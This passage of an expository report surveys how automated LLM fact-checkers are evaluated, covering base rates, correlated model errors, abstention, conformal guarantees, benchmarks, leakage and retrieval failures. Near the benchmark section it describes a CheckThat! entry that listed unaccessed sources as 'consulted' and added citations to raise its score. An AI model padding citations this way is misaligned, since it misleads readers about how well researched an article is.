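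Correction matters because a verdict can become wrong without anyone having made a mistake. If the statistics office later revised its second figure from 220,000 burglaries to 226,000, the fall from 250,000 would be 9.6 per cent and the minister's 12 per cent would no longer match. A system would need a record of which published verdicts relied on the old table. Otherwise it would leave the old verdict standing and reuse it whenever somebody repeated the claim. Fact-checking organisations make such corrections by hand. Logicians have studied a related problem, called belief revision, since the 1980s, but Kekatos and colleagues found nobody applying that work to an archive of fact-checks. They accept that belief revision would cover only part of the job, since newsrooms also have editorial rules and keep track of versions.

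A formal criterion for when two claims match would prevent errors, even though journalists manage without one and developers can ask people to judge matches. Suppose a system has a verdict on "burglaries fell by 12 per cent" and is then given "burglaries fell by more than a tenth". If the first claim is true, so is the second, and the system can safely reuse the verdict. If the first is false because the real fall was 11 per cent, the second is still true, and reusing the verdict would be a mistake. A yes-or-no label for matching pairs would not record this difference.

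The survey's case for formal methods as the remedy is less secure. These are techniques, such as automated proof, whose output a second program can check. Only 30 of the 121 works apply them directly to fact-checking or related problems, while 57 come from other fields and may not transfer well. Translating ordinary language into logic is another weak point. A program can prove that a formula follows from the evidence, but if an LLM mistranslated the claim, the proof doesn't apply to that claim. Kekatos and colleagues call this a "confidently wrong certificate" and consider it worse than having none, because it survives scrutiny that a bare verdict would not. They found no study of how often such mistranslations produce wrong certificates in fact-checking.

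The approach works well for some numerical claims. *VeriFin* (2026) describes a checker for LLM-generated answers about company accounts. LLMs interpret the question and propose a calculation, which the system compares with the company's filings and with documented definitions. A solver, a program that tests whether constraints can all hold at once, then checks the answer. The system abstains if it cannot establish the necessary support. Kekatos and colleagues report that it accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the comparison methods accepted between 6 and 92. However, company filings are unusually orderly, and the solver's decision still depends on whether the system chose the right facts and formula.

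A deeper objection is that a claim can follow logically from true facts and still mislead. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, imagine a system whose only evidence is that tariffs for France will rise by 10 per cent. It checks the claim that tariffs for "either France or some other European countries" will rise by that much. In formal logic, "A or B" follows from A, so the system would accept the claim. But readers would infer that other countries may face higher tariffs, which the evidence does not support.

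Chan and colleagues suggest having an LLM list what readers would probably infer from a claim, then checking those inferences too. They acknowledge that the LLM might invent irrelevant ones. They discuss the objection that people who want to mislead usually just make plain false assertions, and reply that automated systems could learn to produce awkward compound claims that pass logical filters. That seems possible, but the tariff sentence is rather artificial. George Osborne's half-true statement about rising household income is a better example, because a proof using only the favourable period would be valid and still leave readers with the wrong impression.

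Kekatos and colleagues accept the objection as a real limit on formal methods. A proof can establish that the sources support a particular reading of a claim, but not that readers will take the claim that way. The survey's conclusions are also limited, because the team started from a set of search results and followed citations instead of screening every relevant paper. They therefore present the gaps as work they did not find, without claiming that no such work exists.

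### False alarms and the base rate

Most pipelines contain an LLM and cannot prove that their verdicts are correct, so evaluators usually measure how often the verdicts are right. How far to trust a verdict depends on both the system's success rates on true and false claims and the base rate, as the earlier example with 1,000 claims showed.

Suppose 10,000 claims come in and 5 per cent, or 500, are false. A checker with 90 per cent recall flags 450 of them. It also clears 90 per cent of the 9,500 true claims and wrongly flags the other 950. Only 450 of its 1,400 flags are right, a precision of 32 per cent. An editor who reviewed every flag would spend about two thirds of the time on true claims. If the checker cleared 99 per cent of true claims instead, it would wrongly flag only 95, and its precision would be 83 per cent.

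The general formula is:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate is the share of true claims that the checker flags as false. When false claims are rare, reducing this rate raises precision far more than improving recall does. In the example, perfect recall would raise precision only from 32 to 34 per cent.

| Share of claims that are false | Precision, clearing 90% of true claims | Precision, clearing 99% of true claims |
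|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 97% |
| 11% | 53% | 92% |
| 5% | 32% | 83% |
| 2% | 16% | 65% |
| 1% | 8% | 48% |

These base rates are within the range that researchers have measured. Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) found that misinformation made up about 25 per cent of posts on TikTok and 11 per cent on X, with posts weighted by how many people saw them. In the project's earlier round, LinkedIn had the lowest share, at about 2 per cent (Science Feedback, *What our first measurement says about disinformation on major platforms in Europe*). These figures are for posts on topics of public interest, so the share among all factual sentences online is probably lower.

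Overall accuracy can hide the problem. The checker with 32 per cent precision judges 90 per cent of all claims correctly, but a program that called every claim true would judge 95 per cent correctly. Similarly, more than 99 per cent of the claims that the checker clears are true, but 95 per cent of all claims were true to begin with.

The base rate can even change which system is better. In Kim and colleagues' main test, where 54 per cent of the references contained errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91 per cent of the bad references and wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the good ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 48 per cent and wrongly flagged 5 per cent. If only 5 per cent of references were bad and these rates stayed the same, Claude's precision would fall from 87 per cent to about 24 per cent, while Gemini's would be about 33 per cent. A conference that could review only a few flags might prefer Gemini,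 although it would miss about half of the bad references.

### How errors accumulate

A pipeline can also go wrong at several steps on each claim. Suppose it has to interpret the claim, find the right evidence, read it correctly and choose the verdict, and each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, so that a mistake in one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another, all four steps succeed about 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴).

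The same arithmetic applies to a long text. If a system has a 95 per cent chance of judging any one claim correctly, its chance of judging all 20 claims in a text correctly is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of getting all 20 right, it would need a 99.7 per cent chance of judging each one correctly.

Assuming independence makes fairly little difference for the four steps, because the chance that they all succeed lies between 80 and 95 per cent however their errors overlap. The final verdict may be right slightly more often than that, because two mistakes occasionally cancel out. The assumption matters much more for the 20 claims. The system makes one error per text on average either way, but if its errors tend to occur together, more texts will have no errors and others will have many.

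In practice, errors often occur together. One unreliable website can lead to wrong verdicts on every claim in an article, and an ambiguous sentence can spoil both the search and the verdict. Models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. Kekatos and colleagues found guarantees for individual components but no framework that combined them into a guarantee for a whole pipeline. Multiplying the components' success rates does not fill that gap, because it assumes that their errors are independent.

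Correlated errors also make it less useful to consult several models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine LLMs from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence supported the other, contradicted it or did neither. This is close to what a fact-checking system does with evidence. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 99.99 per cent expected from independent votes.

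Kohli converts this overlap into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the panel had about 2.2 effective votes, and adding more models at that correlation could not raise this above 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0 per cent of pairs, almost exactly matching the best single model.

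Some of these pairs were ambiguous even to people, so not every shared "error" was a clear mistake. But Kohli allowed for difficulty and found that it explained only a small part of the shortfall. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer, and so were models from the same developer. GauntletScore requires a second model to confirm an answer that goes against a claim, but this therefore gives less protection than two independent opinions would.

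### Choosing when to answer

A system can reduce its errors by abstaining on the claims where its confidence is lowest. Researchers call this selective prediction. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes such a system as two parts, one that predicts a label and one that decides whether to release it, usually by comparing a confidence score with a threshold. Risk is the share of released verdicts that are wrong, and coverage is the share of claims that receive a verdict. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and plotting risk against coverage at each threshold gives a risk-coverage curve.

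An invented system that has ranked 100 claims by confidence might produce these points:

| Coverage | Wrong verdicts | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| 80% | 8 of 80 | 10% |
| 50% | 2 of 50 | 4% |
| 20% | 0 of 20 | 0% |

This curve falls steeply because the system's confidence predicts its mistakes well. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, risk would stay near 20 per cent at every level of coverage, and abstaining would only reduce the number of verdicts.

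Two systems are therefore hard to compare if they give verdicts on different numbers of claims. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends adjusting one system's threshold until both have the same coverage, then comparing their risk. The Tribunal from the previous section had a slightly higher success rate than the same model asked directly, but it gave 37 fewer verdicts, so the difference does not show that its elaborate procedure was better at avoiding mistakes. The direct method would have done equally well if it had withheld its 37 least certain verdicts and about 15 of them were wrong.

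There is also a minimum amount of abstention that no clever method can avoid. In the invented example, 20 of 100 verdicts are wrong and the target is 10 per cent. Even if the system withheld only wrong verdicts, it would have to withhold at least 11 per cent of the total. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the general rule:

minimum abstention = (error rate − target) / (1 − target)

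A large model with an average error of 24 per cent at picking out names in text must abstain at least 15.6 per cent of the time to meet a 10 per cent error target. A much smaller model with an error of 42 per cent must abstain at least 35.6 per cent of the time. Real systems have to abstain more than this because they also withhold some correct answers.

### Calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that 80 per cent of the verdicts given with 80 per cent confidence are correct. A model's stated confidence may be a poor guide to its accuracy if its calibration hasn't been tested. Kotte found that models reported average confidence of 74 to 97 per cent on tasks where their error ranged from 3 to 80 per cent.

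Calibration alone does not make a system useful. If 5 per cent of claims are false, a program that gives every claim a 95 per cent chance of being true is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish true claims from false ones.

*FakeSpotter* (2026) illustrates a calibration check for a misinformation detector. The tool sorted 153 texts into six bands, from very likely true to very likely misinformation. The share of false texts rose steadily from 9 per cent in the lowest band to 88 per cent in the highest, so the order of the bands was meaningful. But one middle band held only 11 texts, four of them false, so the underlying rate of false texts in that band could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 65 per cent.

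The bands' accuracy also depends on the base rate of false texts, which was just over half in the test. If the tool ran on a stream where only 5 per cent of texts were false, and the true and false texts otherwise resembled those in the test, only about 26 per cent of the texts in the highest band, "very likely misinformation", would be false.

### Conformal guarantees and their limits

Conformal methods use a set of examples with known answers to choose a threshold that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied the idea to LLM-written text by removing the least certain statements. To make a system's notes entirely correct at least 90 per cent of the time, a developer could proceed as follows:

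1. Collect 99 notes, split each into separate statements and have a model score every statement for reliability.
2. Have people mark which statements are correct, judging them against a chosen reference.
3. For each note, find the lowest cut-off that removes every incorrect statement.
4. Put the 99 cut-offs in order and take the 90th.
5. In every new note, delete the statements that score below it.

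If the new note comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, the cut-off it needs is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100, so the chosen cut-off has a 90 per cent chance of being strict enough. The method requires no knowledge of how the LLM works. The guarantee holds even if the reliability score is poor, but the method then deletes more correct statements. With GPT-4, Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of entirely correct biographies from 30 to 80 per cent while keeping most of the statements.

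In this guarantee, "correct" means only that the reference supports the statement, so a statement can count as correct and still be false if the reference is wrong. The 90 per cent is an average over all notes. A system could be right on 95 per cent of notes about statistics and only 70 per cent of notes about images, and still reach 90 per cent overall if four fifths of its notes were about statistics and the rest about images. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) therefore extends the guarantee to separate groups, which requires enough examples from each.

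An empty note also counts as correct because it contains no false statements. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that strict targets often produced empty or uninformative answers. They recommend reporting how many answers are not empty and how many of those are correct. A related approach in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) limits the error rate among the labels a system releases. For a fact-checker, this is closer to a guarantee of precision, because withheld verdicts don't count as correct.

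All these methods assume in some form that old and new examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information and the next claim could just as well have been one of the test claims. News often breaks this assumption. A developer might calibrate a system on an archive of political claims and then use it during an earthquake, when most claims are new and evidence is scarce.

Thresholds can miss their accuracy target when the new statements differ from those used to set them. Chen and colleagues set thresholds with statements written by GPT-4 and applied them to statements from another model. Accuracy sometimes fell below the target, especially on mathematics problems. It also dropped sharply when they replaced some of the correct statements with plausible false ones. Adding enough similar false statements to the calibration data restored accuracy but left many more answers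 empty. Kotte applied thresholds from one dataset to another in 16 cases where the model's error rate on the new data was above the target rate. In 14 of them, the error rate among the released answers was also above the target. A method that received the correct answer after every prediction gave no false assurances in these cases, because it certified nothing.

The guarantee can fail when the software changes, even if the claims stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models at different temperatures (which control how random the output is) and levels of quantization (storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory). Changing either one could break the guarantee. A developer who switches to a cheaper version of a model may therefore have to calibrate the system again, and checking a fresh set of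 99 examples by hand could take hundreds of hours.

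## Benchmarks: how often verdicts are right

Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are sets of claims with known answers. Since 2024, the best results on benchmarks of real claims have ranged from 33 to about 90 per cent, largely because benchmarks differ in what they count as a right answer.

### How AVeriTeC works

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) presents a benchmark of 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) added 1,215 newer claims for a shared task, a competition in which teams run their systems on claims whose answers the organisers keep hidden.

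Several people prepare each claim. One takes the main claim from a fact-checking article and rewrites it so that it makes sense on its own. A second writes the questions a checker would need to ask, answers them from web pages that existed before the claim was made, and chooses one of four labels: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence. A third person sees only the questions and answers and also chooses a label. If the two labels differ, two more people repeat the last two steps. If their labels also differ, the organisers discard the claim.

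Systems can search the web or use a document store that the organisers supply. In 2024 the store held an average of 955 documents per claim. The organisers built it partly by searching for the reference questions and answers, so it includes the pages a system needs and many distracting ones. But one team found that for 297 of 500 claims, the organisers' software had failed to extract the text of at least one reference page correctly.

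A system earns a point for a claim only if its evidence is good enough and its label is right. One 2020 claim in the collection is that the United States had reduced greenhouse emissions in previous years. The reference evidence consists of three questions and answers, which show that emissions were 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 and 6,472 million in 2017, and rose by an estimated 3.4 per cent in 2018. The right label is "conflicting evidence".

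In 2024, a program scored the evidence from 0 to 1 by how closely its wording matched the reference. It paired each reference answer with one of the system's answers and averaged the scores, and the evidence passed if the average reached 0.25. Suppose a system finds the figures for 2007 and 2017 but misses the later rise. If its two answers score 0.5 and 0.4 and the missing one counts as 0, the average is 0.3 and the evidence passes. The two figures show a 12 per cent fall, so the system answers "supported" and gets no point. Answering "conflicting evidence" from the same figures would have earned the point, even though the system hadn't found the later rise that justifies that label.

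Matching by wording also went wrong in practice. For a claim about British teachers' pay, one system reported a starting salary of £22,000 in 2018, as the claim did, but the reference evidence gave £23,720. The system's evidence scored highly because its wording was so similar to the reference, and a human rater also gave it full marks for coverage. Across 278 human-rated samples, the automatic evidence scores barely correlated with the human ratings for coverage.

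The 2025 shared task therefore used an LLM as the judge. Dharamvaram and Hakak explain that the LLM splits the reference evidence into single facts and counts how many of them the system's evidence supports. To pass, the system must support more than half. Differences in wording matter much less under this rule, but the system that found two of the three facts about emissions would still pass and could earn a point with a lucky guess.

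### Scores from 2024 to 2026

| Shared task | Winner and its model | Evidence source | Evidence needed for a point | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC 2024 | InFact, GPT-4o | Supplied store | Wording match of at least 0.25 | 63% |
| AVeriTeC 2025 | AIC CTU, Qwen3-14B | Supplied store | More than half of the reference facts | 33% |
| AVerImaTeC 2026 (images and text) | HUMANE, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Supplied store, with more text extracted | At least 30% of the reference evidence | 55% |

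In 2024, the organisers' simple system scored 11 per cent. HerO, which came second with the open model Llama 3.1 70B, scored 57 per cent. The best system that ran its own Google searches scored 48 per cent.

Papers from that period often quote higher figures for verdict accuracy alone. In *ClaimCheck*, Putta, Devasier and Li (2025) report 75.2 per cent for HerO, which used the supplied store, and 62.6 per cent for their own system, which used a small Qwen model and searched the web. Both figures are for AVeriTeC's 500 development claims. Since 61 per cent of those claims are false, a program that always answered "refuted" would be right on 305 of them, eight fewer than ClaimCheck. GPT-4o without evidence was right on 53.2 per cent.

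The 2025 shared task was harder. Systems had to use open models, run on a single graphics card and take no more than a minute per claim (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025, *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*). The winner scored 33 per cent, but the scoring method had also changed, so this does not mean that systems had become half as good. In *AIC CTU@FEVER 8*, the winning team, Ullrich and Drchal (2025), used the new method to score the output of their 2024 entry, which used GPT-4o, on the development claims. It got 40 per cent, and the much smaller Qwen model got 42. The new method also ranked systems differently. A version of HerO that the organisers ran for comparison scored highest under the old method and tied for lowest under the new one.

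The evidence requirement lowers scores a great deal. On 100 development claims, Dharamvaram and Hakak's system chose the right label for 53.5 per cent but scored only 29 per cent when its evidence also had to pass. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of both its models, the system found more of the evidence and scored 33 per cent, although its labels were slightly less accurate.

The newest of these competitions tests claims that combine images and text. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* that the winner scored 54.5 per cent and the runner-up, which used Gemini 3 Pro, scored 53.7 per cent. A system that used GPT-5.1 came third with 34.7 per cent. The choice of model probably explains only part of that gap, because the teams also collected evidence differently. The winners used browser software to extract pages again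 and gained 24 per cent more text about the written part of the claims.

The automatic scoring may have been unfair to the winning team, which submitted only text, while some of the reference evidence included images. Human raters often considered the text sufficient, and their coverage ratings for this team barely correlated with the automatic scores.

In all three years, systems have done badly on claims without a clear answer. The 2024 winner earned a point on 73 per cent of refuted claims but only 12 per cent of those with not enough evidence and 19 per cent of those with conflicting evidence. According to Pavlíček and colleagues, no system scored above 10 per cent on either group in 2025. In 2026, the winner scored zero on the 21 or so claims with not enough evidence. Better retrieval alone would probably not solve this. When Pavlíček and colleagues supplied the evidence for 300 claims,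 many of them from these two groups, a majority vote of five runs of one model was right on only 196.

Systems also gave verdicts that their own evidence did not justify. In 2024, people read the evidence that systems had submitted and chose their own verdicts. When they chose "not enough evidence", the systems had answered "refuted" 60 per cent of the time.

The scoring encourages this because "Not enough evidence" was the right label for only about 9 per cent of the 2024 test claims, so a system that abstains when unsure will usually get no point. One team stopped its model from using the two rarer labels because the model chose them too often. That makes sense in a competition, but the same system would have to call the station rumour true or false within the hour.

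### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a system has access to the answer. An LLM's training data may include the claim and its published fact-check, or a search may return the fact-check. In either case, the score partly measures how well the system repeats a journalist's work.

Leakage through search happened in the 2024 shared task, when a date-format error let the supplied store include some pages published after the claims, among them fact-checks of those claims. The error affected only the 1,215 newer claims, on which systems averaged 30 per cent, compared with 27 per cent on the older ones. However, one system that used Google instead of the store also did slightly better on the newer claims, so they may have been easier.

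Leakage through training is harder to detect. Only 22 of the 352 test claims in the image competition appeared after January 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro's training data ends. The winning system scored 73 per cent on those 22 and 53 per cent on the rest. Cao and colleagues suggest that evidence about recent events is easier to find. The result is mildly reassuring, but 22 claims are too few to rule out leakage.

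Researchers can avoid testing a model on claims it has already seen by using an older model and newer claims. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) tests GPT-4o, whose training data ends in October 2023, on claims from November 2023 onwards. But this method is of little use for judging current models, which have probably seen many of those claims.

Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026) add new claims to their benchmark, *VeriTaS*, every quarter and have promised to continue until at least the end of 2028. It has 25,000 claims in 54 languages, 1,000 for each quarter from the start of 2020 to the start of 2026. Many include images or video. Software collects the claims from fact-checkers' articles, and four LLMs read each article and convert its verdict into a score from −1 (false or misleading) to +1 (accurate), with 0 for not enough information. When people scored a sample of 204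 claims, their scores fell in the same category as the software's (negative, uncertain or positive) for 97.5 per cent of them.

The main measure is the squared difference between a system's score and the reference, averaged over all claims. If the reference is +1, the penalty is 0 for a score of +1, 1 for a score of 0 and 4 for a score of −1. A system that can only abstain (0) or give a firm verdict (+1 or −1) should therefore give a verdict only if it is at least 75 per cent sure. A system that can give scores in between can do better still, for example by giving 0.4 to a claim that is probably true. This measure rewards caution much more than AVeriTeC's does.

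The results suggest that leakage is substantial. Rothermel and colleagues tested models without web search on claims from the whole period. The average error rose from about 0.6 for claims that predate the end of a model's training data to more than 0.8 for later ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from about 0.3 to more than 0.7. The growing share of videos does not explain the increase, because the error rose in the same way for text-only claims.

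The fairest comparison uses claims from the first quarter of 2026, which are too recent to be in any tested model's training data. Half of these claims are accurate, so a program that labeled every claim false would be right about half the time.

| Model | Right without search | Right with search | Error without search | Error with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% | 90% | 0.45 | 0.18 |
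| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 91% | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 77% | 87% | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 77% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 60% | 0.83 | 0.84 |

Without search, Claude was right much less often than Gemini but had a lower error, probably because it gave more cautious scores when its confidence was low. With search, both were right about 90 per cent of the time. No model reached the error of 0.1 that Rothermel and colleagues consider acceptable. Every model in the table now has successors, which probably do better, but these claims may have been in the training data of some successors, which would need testing on claims from a later quarter.

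More elaborate systems did not help. The specialised fact-checking system DEFAME had an error of 0.28 using Claude, while Claude with just a search tool had an error of 0.18. Loki, another system, was right only 52 per cent of the time using Claude because it rated nearly every claim false or misleading. GPT-5.2 with search had a milder form of this bias, with an error of 0.54 on accurate claims and 0.17 on the others. In an ordinary stream of claims, where most are true, this bias would produce many false alarms.

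LLMs produced most of the accurate claims in VeriTaS by correcting false ones, because only about 0.3 per cent of the fact-checks collected for it concerned accurate claims. Rothermel and colleagues found no sign that the rewritten claims were easier to judge, though they acknowledge that some sound unnatural and that a system trained to spot them might gain an advantage. VeriTaS also scores only the verdict, so a system can get credit for a correct verdict it reached for the wrong reason.

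### Long answers and full articles

AVeriTeC and VeriTaS test one claim at a time, but an AI-written answer may contain dozens. *Long-form Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) introduced SAFE, a checker for such answers. An LLM splits the answer into individual facts, rewrites each one to make sense on its own, and drops those irrelevant to the question. For each remaining fact, it runs a series of Google searches and then decides whether the results support the fact.

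Wei and colleagues compared SAFE's verdicts on about 16,000 facts with earlier judgments by crowdworkers, and the two agreed 72 per cent of the time. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements themselves. They sided with SAFE in 76 and with the crowdworkers in 19, and found both wrong in five. If SAFE and the crowdworkers were also right whenever they agreed, SAFE would be right about 93 per cent of the time and the crowdworkers about 77 per cent. But nobody checked the cases of agreement, so both figures could be too high. SAFE also had an advantage because it could search the web, while the crowdworkers had worked from Wikipedia. The comparison shows that SAFE can replace cheap human labels, but it did not include professional fact-checkers.

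SAFE tries to check statements that nobody could verify, while a successor called VeriScore skips them. *DeepFact* (2026), which tests checkers on long research reports, notes that SAFE judges claims from the short snippets that a search returns. A snippet may be enough to check a date of birth, but a claim about a scientific result can depend on conditions stated elsewhere in the paper that reports it.

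*DeepFact* also found that some apparent errors come from flaws in the benchmarks. Its checker's verdicts sometimes differed from the labels in three older benchmarks, and experts re-examined those cases. Some were probably mistakes by the checker. In others, the label did not fit the evidence, or the claim was too vague or subjective to have a single right answer.

Full fact-checking articles are harder still to score. The CheckThat! 2026 competition averaged four measures: how well the article's content agreed with the professional article (entailment), whether its citations were accurate, whether they were complete, and how many of the supplied sources it covered. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* reports results for the entry that came third of nine, which used a small Llama model, and for the organisers' simple system, which used GPT-5-mini.

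| Measure | Organisers' system | Third-placed entry |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.298 | 0.295 |
| Citation precision | 0.223 | 0.240 |
| Citation recall | 0.240 | 0.276 |
| Evidence coverage | 0.329 | 0.902 |
| Average | 0.272 | 0.428 |

Nearly all of the improvement is in coverage. If the entry had only matched the organisers' system on that measure, its average would have been 0.285. Some of the coverage came from a shortcut. The software ended the article with a sentence listing sources it had "consulted" but could not access, including pages it had set aside as empty or irrelevant. It also added a citation for any source the article mentioned but had not cited properly. The developers acknowledge that these steps were meant to raise the score and did not check whether a source supported the text. Listing unused sources makes an article look better researched to readers than it is.

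### When people disagree about the label

Inconsistency in the reference labels limits how often a system can agree with them, unless it learns the habits of the people who chose them. In the original AVeriTeC data, annotators' agreement on verdicts was 0.619 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This means two people chose the same label for roughly 70 to 80 per cent of claims, depending on how chance is calculated. Further rounds of annotation resolved some disagreements, and the dataset excludes the claims that remained in dispute. The final labels are therefore more reliable than 0.619 suggests, but the claims are also clearer than those a working system would meet.

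Labels from different fact-checking organisations are less consistent. Altoe, Pinto and Pinto, in *Explainable Automatic Fact-Checking for Journalists Augmentation in the Wild*, cite a 2018 study that found very low agreement between two major organisations on the accuracy of the same claims. They argue that searching for the best match with human labels may be "purely academic", and that a system tuned to one organisation's labels may do badly on another's.

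They prefer soft accuracy, which counts an answer as right if it is at most one step away on the scale. On PolitiFact's six-point scale, "true" would count as correct for a claim rated "mostly true". This is reasonable where neighbouring labels have no clear boundary, but it makes high scores much easier to get. If all six labels were equally common, random guessing would score 17 per cent on ordinary accuracy and 44 per cent on soft accuracy. A program that always answered "half true" would score 50 per cent on soft accuracy.

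Disagreement matters less for a system that makes narrow statements. People who disagree over whether the claim about American emissions deserves "supported" or "conflicting evidence" can easily agree that emissions fell between 2007 and 2017 and rose in 2018. A benchmark that scores only labels gives a system no credit for reporting those facts.

### What most tests leave out

Almost all of these claims come from published fact-checks, so a journalist has already judged each one worth checking and found enough material to write about it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) points out that the standard benchmarks also assume clean and complete evidence.

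These tests are poorly suited to fresh rumours. To prevent leakage, AVeriTeC and VeriTaS exclude evidence published after the claim, but the evidence that settles a rumour about a new event usually appears later. For the station rumour, it might be a statement the operator published two hours afterwards, which a system would not be allowed to use. The tests therefore cannot measure whether a system delays its verdict when it should, or updates it once better evidence arrives.

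Fact-checkers traced only about 4 per cent of the newer AVeriTeC test claims to a satirical source. VeriTaS usually rates satire as false or misleading because its scores don't reflect the author's intent, and Rothermel and colleagues list this as a problem for future work. A system that treated satire as sincere would therefore do well on VeriTaS's satirical claims.

Benchmark scores also don't measure how well a system chooses what to check. A system that gets 90 per cent of benchmark verdicts right could still mostly check posts that nobody needed checked.

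## Diagnostic studies: where the errors arise

A benchmark score shows how often a system is wrong, but not which step caused the error. To find that step, researchers can trace a wrong verdict back through the system's records, or replace one step's output with the right answer and see how much the verdicts improve. They can also plant a known error in a text and test whether a checker finds it. These studies cover different systems and kinds of claim, so their error rates cannot be added together.

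### Splitting a text into claims

A checker that receives a whole text must first break it into claims. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence stating that a prime minister announced a $50 billion stimulus and that unemployment fell to 3.8 per cent. If the system doesn't split such a sentence, it may accept both claims on evidence for only one. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports this as a recurring mistake.

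Splitting a claim can also cause errors, because a fragment may lose a condition that mattered. Suppose the minister says that burglaries fell by 12 per cent in towns with new street lighting. A system that splits off "burglaries fell by 12 per cent" would compare it with national figures and might refute something the minister never said. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes the opposite mistake, in which a system accepts a claim because evidence supports a fragment of it, although the context defeats the whole claim. Asking an LLM to repair a bad split may not help, since the repair can create new compound claims. Kekatos and colleagues call the evidence on splitting mixed, and found no criterion for when the pieces preserve the truth of the original.

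Some errors go unchecked because the system never extracts the claims that contain them. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted one error in each of 380 AI-written medical answers and ran a simplified version of SAFE, a checker that splits an answer into facts and searches for each. In 11 per cent of the answers, the planted error did not appear among the claims to be checked. The share rose to 36 per cent when the error was needless urgency, such as sending someone with a tension headache to an emergency department, perhaps because advice is harder to restate as a fact. Another splitting method, which produced about 170 claims per answer instead of 36, might have missed fewer errors, but they lacked the resources to check that many claims.

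Narrow wording, citations and abstention cannot help when the software fails to extract a claim. A human reviewer can notice the missing claim, but only if they see the original text beside the list of extracted claims.

### Finding the evidence

In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (August 2026), Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues measured how much retrieval matters by giving the same models either documents found by a search or evidence chosen by human annotators. They tested two versions of Llama 3.1 on four collections of claims: AVeriTeC, biomedical claims, climate claims with evidence from Wikipedia, and social media posts about the climate with evidence from scientific abstracts. Accuracy was 14 to 22 percentage points higher with the annotators' evidence, depending on the model and the collection.

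Many searches failed because the claim and the evidence used different words. For a post like "LOL the ice caps are disappearing fast", which shares almost no words with the abstracts that would support it, the search returned a document about sea-surface temperatures. On average, about 5 per cent of the distinct words in a climate post and its correct evidence appeared in both, compared with 12 per cent in the Wikipedia collection. Expert language caused similar trouble, as when a search for a drug that "inhibits" tumour growth missed a sentence with "suppresses" instead.

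Searching by meaning instead of by keyword helped a great deal with the biomedical claims. But on the climate posts, even the best method, from the SANCTUARY system, found only 26 per cent of the relevant abstracts in its first 20 results. Other claims required evidence from several documents. Confirming that the Arctic is warming twice as fast as the rest of the world required combining two Wikipedia passages, but the search returned only one of them.

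Poor evidence can make a system less accurate than no evidence. The smaller Llama model judged 53 per cent of the climate posts correctly without documents, but only 28 per cent with retrieved ones. Retrieval also hurt a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 63 AVeriTeC claims. It got 55 right with the correct evidence, 51 with no evidence and 24 with retrieved documents. Letting it search again when it was unsure raised the last figure to 30.

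Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck even for the strongest models. The Claude test probably exaggerates the effect of retrieval, because its search was a simple keyword match that supplied three passages. Claude's training data probably also included fact-checks of many of these older claims, which would explain why it did so well without evidence. Some of its errors may have been sensible abstentions, which count as wrong even if the documents were irrelevant. On the new claims in VeriTaS, ordinary web search made an earlier Claude model much more accurate.

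Abstention is the best safeguard against failed retrieval if the system assesses the documents before it gives a verdict. Better searching would help more, but it would not prevent every error. On the climate posts, the smaller Llama model gained 14 points when it was given correct evidence, less than the 24 it had lost by using retrieved documents. It apparently also had trouble comparing formal abstracts with informal posts.

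### Reading silence as an answer

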